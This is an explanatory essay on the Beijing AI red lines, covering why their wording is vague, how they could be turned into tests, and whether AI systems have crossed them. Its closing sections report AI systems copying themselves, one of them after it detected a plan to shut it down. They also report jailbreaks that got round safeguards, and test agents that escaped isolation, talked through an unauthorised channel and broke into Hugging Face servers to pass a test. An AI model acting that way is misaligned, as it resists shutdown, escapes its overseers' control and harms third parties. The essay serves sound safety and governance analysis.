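Real signatories do not decide independently. They read the same papers, and the organisers chose them partly for their views, so their objections tend to cluster. In the extreme case, the 13 Beijing signatories who worked in China would all decide alike, and so would the other 11. The clause would then need only two acceptances, and if each had a probability of 0.95, it would pass about 90 per cent of the time. But clustering can also block a clause. If a precise limit on cyberattacks would ban something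 one government is building, everyone with ties to that government may object at once.

Discussion also changes the odds. If it persuades four in five of the people who would have refused, each person's chance of accepting rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the chance of unanimity rises from 29 to 79 per cent. Discussion can also lower the odds, when one participant raises a problem that nobody else had noticed.

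Loosening the wording is often quicker than persuading someone to change their mind. If one participant thinks a threshold of 10 million dollars is too low and another thinks it is too high, both can accept "serious financial losses" within a minute. The Beijing group had only a day before it met officials, which left little time to resolve such disagreements.

### Agreement without shared reasons

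*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) offers a theory of how people who disagree on principles can still agree on rules. Sunstein observed that people in legal disputes often settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave the fundamental principle open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He thought this helped keep societies stable and let people who differ show each other respect.

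The Beijing red line on weapons works partly by letting signatories agree for different reasons. One may fear terrorists, another a rival state, and another an AI system that seeks weapons for its own ends. They don't have to settle which danger is greatest to agree that no system should help anyone design a nerve agent.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended such agreements for AI policy. It proposed that researchers who emphasise near-term problems and those who emphasise long-term ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. For example, both groups might support compulsory reporting of AI incidents. The same approach seems to suit scientists from rival countries.

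Sunstein's 1995 account explains the qualifiers less well, because it describes people who agree on particulars but not on an abstraction. With "unduly", the Beijing signatories agreed on an abstraction and left out the particulars. Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), fits better because it also covers agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, which he considered crucial to making constitutions. But a country with a constitution usually has courts that decide, case by case, what the abstract words cover. Nobody does this for the Beijing statement, though the Venice text that IDAIS published leaves room for an international body to set standards "over time".

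A less flattering explanation would be what diplomats call constructive ambiguity. CIE's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* defines it as choosing a word so ambiguous that both sides can accept it without giving up their contradictory positions. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* traces the technique to Henry Kissinger in the 1970s, but a famous example dates from 1967, when the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text omits "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as meaning some of them and Arab governments as meaning all of them.

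Sunstein's agreements and constructive ambiguity can produce equally short texts, but the difference matters when a new case comes up. People who agree on a rule for different reasons will mostly judge the case alike, while people who used vague wording to hide a dispute will judge it differently and resume the dispute. A researcher could easily test which describes the Beijing group by giving the signatories descriptions of twenty AI systems and asking each of them separately which systems cross a red line. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

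### Three sources of vagueness

Some vagueness is unintentional. D'Amato (2010), in *Purposeful Ambiguity as International Legal Strategy*, distinguished the ambiguities that drafters create on purpose from the unclear edges of words such as "state", which clearly applies to Poland but less clearly to Vatican City. The vagueness in the Beijing red lines could have come from three sources.

One reason is that a loose word can hide a disagreement. More research won't resolve that disagreement, because the parties already know what they want and someone has to give way.

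Another reason is that the scientists didn't know where the danger begins. In March 2024, nobody could say how much help from an AI system would make a biological attack significantly more likely. Experiments can reduce this kind of vagueness without anyone having to concede an argument.

The signatories may also have wanted the text to outlast changes in technology. That is a good reason to use general words but a weaker one to use vague words, because drafters can usually make a rule last by making it general without making it vague. A park that banned horse-drawn carriages in 1880 would have needed a new rule when the car arrived, but a ban on vehicles would have covered both. People mostly agree on what counts as a vehicle, whereas two people can watch an AI system take an action and disagree about whether the word "unduly" applies.

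The table gives the likeliest source of each Beijing qualifier.

| Wording | Likeliest source | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "explicit human approval and assistance" | Ignorance | Fairly high | The organisers later wrote that the criteria were unclear |
| "unduly" | Hidden disagreement | Moderate | No experiment can show which gains in power are improper |
| "substantially" | Ignorance | Moderate | The London group gave a baseline once studies existed |
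| "autonomously" | Wish to last | Low | It covers any method of attack, but not how much human help is too much |
| "serious" | Hidden disagreement | Low | The group could have named a sum without any research |
| "or equivalent harm" | Wish to last | Moderate | It catches harms that nobody had foreseen |
| "consistently" | Ignorance | Low | Nobody knew what rate of successful deception would be dangerous |

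The best evidence on why the wording is loose concerns human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, published a year after the Beijing meeting, says the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, are among its 13 authors. They would have had little reason to draw attention to the phrase if it had been deliberately vague.

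The argument that "unduly" hides disagreement rests on the word itself. People with very different views about who should control AI can all oppose undue power, and they would probably stop agreeing if they had to list examples. But lawyers also use words like "reasonable" when they agree on every case they can think of and can't list them all. The Beijing signatories may have chosen "unduly" for the same reason.

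Haste could also explain the loose wording in any row of the table. A group with one day to agree on five prohibitions may not have discussed the word "serious". Without published drafts, nobody outside the meeting can rule this out.

### What loose wording buys and what it costs

Loose wording helped the Beijing group get Chinese executives and Western academics to sign the same list within two days. It also lets regulators decide later what counts as substantial help with a weapon, without asking anyone to reconsider whether AI systems should give it.

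Leaving the details until later also avoids committing to the wrong ones. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a scientist at a leading AI company who said that any threshold chosen now might look "pretty silly" in hindsight. AI systems might reach it and turn out to be harmless, and the rule would then block useful progress. The scientist was arguing against fixed red lines altogether, but the argument also supports waiting to set the details.

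YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that ambiguity can do good when everyone involved consents to it. The Beijing signatories seem to meet that condition among themselves. The text they signed says openly that researchers still have to operationalise the lines, so none of them could have thought the work was finished. But a minister who knows the list only from a headline has not consented to its ambiguity.

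The main drawback of the loose wording is that nobody can show that a system has crossed a line. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, discuss Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. "Leads" here means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A company working like this could say that its AI improves only with explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless", and that a company complies with the Beijing line only if humans continue to understand the work. The wording supports both positions, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

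Readers also change the wording when they restate the red lines, as the organisers did in their press release. Field and colleagues quote the replication line in full in their interview questions, but their introduction leaves out "be able to" and "assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* uses "be able to" in its summary and "be allowed to" in its main text.

These slips are easy to make because nothing yet depends on the exact wording. They are not strictly a result of vagueness, since "able" is a fairly clear word. If specialists with no reason to weaken the line can change its meaning by accident, governments and companies that would benefit from a weaker line will probably go further.

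Vague wording in a diplomatic agreement can cause problems much later. Brookings blames constructive ambiguity for prolonging and eventually dooming the Oslo process, the Israeli-Palestinian peace talks that began in the 1990s, though it is hard to know whether clearer wording would have produced a better agreement or none. The Beijing red lines carry a similar risk. China and the United States could each believe they agree on a limit and not discover that they disagree until an AI system is close to it.

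### Does the measure follow the line?

Critics have complained about the word "unduly", about human approval and, at Futurism, about how vaguely the Venice statement describes the risks. Defenders answer that a red line is agreed first and the way to measure it is worked out later. The Beijing signatories promised to do this, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how it could work. Policymakers, regulators and experts first identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable or definitely unacceptable. They then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity hardly matters. For power seeking, an agent that asks its user for more computing time would be acceptable, while one that secretly gives itself an administrator's account would not. The experts would then debate cases such as an agent that accepts new permissions without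 being told why it needs them.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI made a precautionary argument for red lines that supports the same order. If governments wait until they can measure a danger exactly, they may not agree on a limit until systems have passed it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that setting red lines too early could hold back useful work, but that setting them too late would make them useless when people needed them.

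In arms control, a loosely worded ban on chemical weapons was eventually followed by a detailed one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in about 350 words. It didn't list chemicals or provide for inspections, and states argued for decades about whether it covered tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages. It bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them, provides for inspections, and forbids tear gas as a method of warfare.

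The Protocol's wording was mostly general, so it plainly covered newly invented poison gases. The Convention's lists are more precise but go out of date faster, and in 2019 its members had to amend them to add the novichok nerve agents.

Drawing the line first and working out how to measure it later succeeded for chemical weapons, but the measure took 68 years. In that time Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, although both had joined the Geneva Protocol. The Beijing signatories wanted their lines operationalised before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them, a standard the chemical weapons ban would have fallen far short of.

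Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years, but they have not settled the details. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, they agree on some principles, such as that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They still have no agreed definition of the weapons, even though their expert group spent ten days in 2025 going through a draft text.

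Two of the disputes look like quibbles:

- China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to remove it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects.
- India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Most others thought that "select" already includes "identify", and that adding the extra word could make the scope too narrow.

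Bruun and colleagues think these arguments reflect a deeper dispute about which weapons a future agreement should leave unrestricted. Each state has an interest in the answer, so better technical knowledge will not settle the dispute.

The group's chair has proposed a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states have endorsed it, but states still disagree about whether international humanitarian law requires such control and judgment. Some, including Austria and Pakistan, say it already does. The United States says human control and judgment are a useful way to comply with the law but not a legal requirement.

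The expert group works by consensus, so a few states can block a precise definition. Supporters of a ban could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where decisions don't need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That could produce a precise text, but perhaps without the states whose weapons matter most. The United States, China and Russia, for example, have not joined the landmine ban. IDAIS would face the same trade-off between precision and broad support if its participants voted.

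Two cases are too few to show how often loose wording is later made precise, but they suggest when it is likely to be. Countries slowly agreed on detailed rules for chemical weapons when much of the remaining work was technical, such as listing chemicals and designing inspections. Work on detailed rules for autonomous weapons has stalled because every definition decides whose weapons are allowed. This suggests that "substantially" is fairly likely to be defined more precisely, because researchers can measure how much an AI system helps people. A precise definition of "unduly" is less likely, because any definition would favour some view of who should hold power.

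The phrase about human approval could be loose because the scientists disagreed or because they didn't know enough to be more specific. For the *Bare Minimum Mitigations* paper, 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking spent two days discussing the risks of automated AI research. They reached general agreement on two thresholds and four recommendations, which suggests that the gap in the Beijing text was mostly due to a lack of knowledge. But the paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so no company had to slow down because of them.

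Agreeing on tighter wording may get harder. In March 2024 AI systems did little of the research at AI companies, so few people had a reason to fight over the wording of a rule on self-improvement. As companies hand more of their research to AI systems, each can work out how a given definition would restrict its work. Gaps that the signatories left because they didn't know enough can then turn into disagreements, and waiting for better measurements makes it more likely that the parties will have taken positions before the measurements arrive.

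## How can a one-sentence red line be turned into a test?

To operationalise a red line, someone has to turn a sentence into a test with a measure, a cut-off and a consequence. The Beijing line on weapons is a good one to try, because researchers have already run a large experiment on something close to its subject. The line says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A regulator who wanted to test a system against it would have to make six decisions:

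1. Name the actor and the harm. The actor might be a novice with almost no laboratory experience, and the harm might be making a virus from its genetic sequence.
2. Choose a baseline, such as what the same novice can do with the internet but no AI.
3. Choose a measure, such as the share of novices who finish the work within eight weeks.
4. Fix a cut-off. "Substantially" might mean that AI at least doubles that share.
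5. Set an early-warning threshold below the cut-off, so that stricter testing starts before a system crosses the line.
6. State what happens at each level. A system above the warning level might need a larger trial, and one above the cut-off might not go on sale.

The Beijing signatories did not specify a baseline, so a dangerous model could pass the test because earlier models already offered the same help. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this, but that baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year because testers cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

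### What makes a line verifiable

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for a red line to be defined precisely enough to test whether a system will cross it. It also calls for systems to stay within the line for essentially all human inputs, including those from people who try hard to get around the safeguards, so a low error rate in ordinary use is not enough.

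A limit on what a system may tell people has to specify how many attempts the testers get and how skilled they are. In late 2025, the UK government published developers' own results in an update to the International AI Safety Report. Attackers who had ten attempts at a model got past its safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, the safeguards would hold about 93 per cent of the time in a test that allowed one attempt per request, but an attacker with 50 attempts would get through about 97 per cent of the time.

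The OECD article's version of a weapons line requires a system to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never give an unauthorised user "detailed, actionable assistance". Testing for this is easier than testing for an increase in ability, because evaluators need only a set of requests and someone to judge the answers. But the test would count an answer as a violation even if a textbook contained the same details. It could also miss a long series of harmless-looking answers that together helped someone a great deal.

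The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the ideas of 76 experts from 16 countries, who met behind closed doors in London in December 2025. The ideas had notable support but not full consensus, according to The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The participants' weapons line forbids responses that can help malicious actors develop such weapons. It sets no threshold for how much help is too much, so it is much wider than the Beijing line, which forbids only substantial help. One suggested safeguard would stop AI systems from producing protein sequences that could go into a weapon, but it might also stop some vaccine research.

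The participants suggested a way to test whether AI raises the ability to manipulate others beyond an acceptable level, though the report doesn't quantify that level. Researchers would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The same design would also suit the red line on weapons, and the AI-only group would become more important as systems do more of the work themselves.

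Several participants argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could leave some harms permanently unaddressed. The objection is strong for psychological harm, which varies between people and may take years to appear. It is weaker for weapons, because researchers can measure whether AI helps with the necessary skills before anyone gets hurt.

There was strong agreement that independent testers should examine models before release. Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk, and licensed private certifiers would work out the technical criteria and check companies against them. A company that failed could lose its operating licence. This division suits red lines because choosing a cut-off is mostly political, while designing a test is mostly technical. But if companies could choose their certifier, the most lenient one might get the most business.

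### The weapons line with real numbers

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made most of these decisions for the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts without instruction or ready-made protocols. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

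The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

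Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the trial's five tasks, which included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose "substantially" means doubling. Both intervals include 2, so the trial cannot say whether the models crossed the line. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cut-off. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies these probabilities:

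| If "substantially" means multiplying success by | Chance that the models did so |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1% |

The same assumption gives an 85 per cent chance that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues reported 85.5 per cent, so the other figures are probably close too.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who had to be 95 per cent sure that the models crossed the line could not show this at any of these cut-offs. A developer who had to be 95 per cent sure that they did not cross it could do so only at the cut-off of 3. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers. With a cut-off of doubling and a 95 per cent standard, their rule would have kept these models off the market, at least without safety filters.

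A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues calculated that theirs had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about four times as many people, or about 320 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The researchers had expected the tasks to be easier and planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Both predictions were of more than a doubling, so that cut-off would have seemed achievable before the trial.

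Growing cells was much easier for the participants. In the internet group, 55.3 per cent succeeded, against 68.8 per cent with AI. A success rate above half cannot double, so a limit based on doubling would permit any amount of AI help with that task. A limit in percentage points would avoid this problem, but a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent would barely count towards it, even though ten times as many people could then do the work.

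Counting only finished tasks also misses help that brings someone close to success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. A regulator worried about people who keep trying for a year might care more about those results than about who finished in eight weeks.

Testers could also get the answer they wanted by choosing a measure after seeing the results. The advantage of using AI to grow cells was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but not among all 153 participants. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance. They adjusted some criteria later, including the amount of virus participants had to produce, but they changed that one before finding out who had used AI. A regulator would need a similar rule, especially if the company whose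 model was being tested paid for the trial. The funders of this trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they had no authority over the design.

The trial only partly tests the Beijing sentence. The participants made something rather than designing it, so the result is more relevant to the biological weapons convention, which the signatories also invoked, than to the word "design". They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and none of them was an expert. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because later models and more practised users might do better.

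A trial like this is also too slow to use for each release decision. Two new models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, take much less time. Leading models already beat experts on several biology benchmarks, but the trial suggests that high scores overstate how much the models help novices in a laboratory. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to an early-warning threshold than to a red line, because a false alarm at an early-warning threshold leads only to more testing.

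### The Shanghai framework

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, which work much like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. The laboratory's July 2025 framework with Concordia AI applies the yellow lines to particular dangers.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the framework's biological red lines, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is wider than the Beijing line because it covers acquiring and spreading an agent as well as designing one. It also has no word like "substantially", so read literally it rules out even slight help. It is narrower because it covers only biological agents.

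The framework prescribes benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests knowledge useful in research. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on its development or release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the framework to sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and put none in red. But the trial suggests that a benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a model has lowered a practical barrier.

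In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the framework. They define red lines as "unacceptable outcomes" in areas that include cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They do not name nuclear weapons, but they do name manipulation, which is not on the Beijing list. Because outcomes depend on more than a model's ability, they also consider where people use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of a line.

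Tse and colleagues want lower warning levels for open-weight models, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The Beijing limits on ability don't distinguish between open-weight and other models.

Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement. But that statement's influence is hard to establish. As examples of major reports of scientific consensus on AI, the executive summary lists the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a report by a UN panel, but no IDAIS statement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does cite IDAIS when it lists the five Beijing dangers, but describes them more mildly, as capabilities that require "preventive safeguards and constraints".

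### OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The second version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Neither policy appears to cite the Beijing statement.

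| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Any "actors" | Weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear ones |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work | Highly dangerous new threats, or known ones if the model works alone |
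| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | More capable groups, such as teams with expert support | Novel chemical or biological weapons |

The companies are more specific than the Beijing signatories about the actor and the harm. OpenAI also names the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High level. But their narrower definitions seem to leave a gap. A model that helped a team of experts make a known nerve agent much faster might not reach any of the four company thresholds, because the lower threshold in each pair is about novices and the upper one is mainly about new weapons. The Beijing line would cover it if the help was substantial. The companies' thresholds are wider in one respect, since they cover making a weapon as well as designing it.

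The companies have not defined the cut-off precisely either. OpenAI's High level applies when a model gives "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's thresholds apply when a model helps significantly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. The UK government's update found that company policies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the policies differ in how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds, and in whether they provide for deleting a dangerous model or only pausing work on it.

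OpenAI's levels also carry milder consequences than the Beijing red lines. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Neither level permanently bans a model. For weapons the difference is smaller than it looks, because reliable safeguards could also keep a model within the Beijing line.

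In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because, according to the UK government's update, their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies treated uncertainty as a reason to act, much as the Beijing burden of proof would require, but they made the decision themselves.

OpenAI's framework differs more from the Beijing red lines on copying and deception. It lists autonomous replication, attempts to undermine safeguards, and nuclear and radiological dangers as research topics and sets no High or Critical levels for them. It does set levels for cyberattacks, and High includes models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, with no minimum financial loss. A model that could cause serious losses only at poorly defended companies would cross the Beijing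 line but might not reach High.

OpenAI's most precise threshold is for self-improvement, where the Beijing wording is so broad that it could cover a small gain in speed. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. This threshold has a measure, a baseline and a cut-off, but the company could confirm that a model had crossed it only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI therefore pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than human scientists, though someone must still judge what counts as better.

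## Have AI systems already crossed the lines?

By December 2026 researchers had some evidence on whether AI systems had crossed each of the five Beijing lines, though few of their tests used the Beijing wording. Because that wording is loose, it helps to judge each line under both a strict and a lenient reading. Under the strict reading, every doubt counts against the AI system, so a laboratory demonstration is enough, even if the effect is small, and "able" refers to the model by itself, with its safeguards off. Under the lenient reading, doubts count in the system's favour, so a crossing has to happen in realistic conditions and on a scale that would alarm most people.

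### Replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to claim that AI systems had crossed a red line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. Then they told it to replicate itself on the same machine and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model ever refused. The researchers avoided OpenAI's models because a "copy" would still have depended on OpenAI's servers.

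The set-up made copying easy. The model's files were in the folder where the system started, the machine had room for two copies, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The researchers had also asked for the copy. On a strict reading of the red line, this doesn't matter, because the systems did the work without human assistance.

The Fudan group set a harder task in a second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). It gave 32 systems ten trials each. A system had to log in to a separate virtual machine with details the researchers supplied, move its own files there, work out which software was missing and start the copy. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, and one small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in 30 per cent. The results suggest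 that some models had this ability as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing signatories asked for tests to be ready before there was a meaningful risk.

The 21 systems that never succeeded may still be able to copy themselves. A system that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten trials in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues also describe a case in which a system working on an unrelated task detected a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. This is closer to evidence of propensity, but the researchers had built the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the case doesn't show how often a system would copy itself in other settings.

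Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a stricter standard, defining self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt. Its RepliBench tests cover the skills a system would need to spread across the internet, such as passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The Fudan systems did well at installing themselves, probably because the researchers had given them a machine to use.

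AISI designed RepliBench to identify models that probably can't replicate because they can't do the component tasks. A model that passes all the tasks might still fail to put them together. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that, according to the institute, there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting it spontaneously.

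Tests in 2026 came closer to real conditions. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and start a working copy there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that a small Qwen model spread to computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81 per cent, but it installed Qwen instead of itself because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's files. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, so only their results count towards the Beijing line.

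Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected even a medium level of monitoring in a real company to make a difference, because an AI system that moved 100 gigabytes of its own files at every step would be easy to notice.

Anthropic studied whether AI models could replicate themselves on poorly secured household devices. In October 2026 it reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic projected that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept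 improving at the same rate. It also said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

AI systems crossed the red line on replication in 2024, on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, nobody has shown that they crossed it, because the researchers had prepared or weakened the target in every successful case.

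### Improvement

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AISI's leaders gave context for the figure in a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that AI already played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, but that the company had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did almost six eight-hour working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

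METR, an outside group, spent months investigating Anthropic with unusually deep access. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's newsletter commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

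Humans still approve and assist this work. AISI's *Technical primer*, also from 30 November, says people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Supervision at Anthropic includes correcting Claude's course, which is assistance as well as approval. So on the lenient reading, no system has crossed the line.

The quality of that approval is less certain. An OpenAI researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking six days' worth of agent work would have 80 minutes for each day's worth. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding meaningless, and would probably say that some of this work already lacks meaningful approval.

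It is harder to judge whether systems have crossed the Beijing line on a strict reading, because these figures describe how companies use their models, while the line limits what a system is able to do. A model may be able to work without human approval even if its company requires approval for every change. If it can complete most of a research task from a short request, it could presumably also make its own code slightly more efficient without supervision. The Beijing wording sets no minimum size for an improvement, so systems have probably crossed the line on a strict reading, though few people would worry about such a small gain.

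### Weapons

No public evidence shows that an AI system has helped anyone build a weapon of mass destruction, but a system would cross the Beijing line just by substantially increasing people's ability to design one. The best evidence is about biology, and it is mixed.

In mid-2024, according to AISI, a model first beat human experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The best models later scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts. Since mid-2025, models have also beaten experts when the question includes a photograph, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish. That matters for novices, who often can't describe what has gone wrong.

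AISI's own studies also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because keener people both ask more questions and work harder. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which had a comparison group without AI, found no clear benefit on its main measure.

Leading developers added safeguards in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, but these don't reliably stop experts. In every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, which gets round the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. For biological requests, this took its experts 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. But anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model,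 so making jailbreaks slower doesn't prevent misuse of those models.

On a strict reading, AI systems have probably crossed the line for biology, because the London signatories described them helping with virology protocols, and planning laboratory work is arguably part of designing a biological weapon. On a lenient reading, they have not been shown to cross it, because none of these studies tested weapon design and the benefit in a laboratory is uncertain. The evidence also doesn't show whether systems have crossed the line for nuclear weapons.

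### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one system and accessed some private information. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in activity involving Hugging Face.

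The agents seem to have acted autonomously. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did so to find answers that would help them pass the test, according to Fortune (2026). Sharma is more cautious and points out that the AI incidents of 2026 did not involve systems independently launching attacks "in the wild", since most began in deliberately difficult tests. This attack did start in a test, but it targeted a real company's servers, which no person had chosen.

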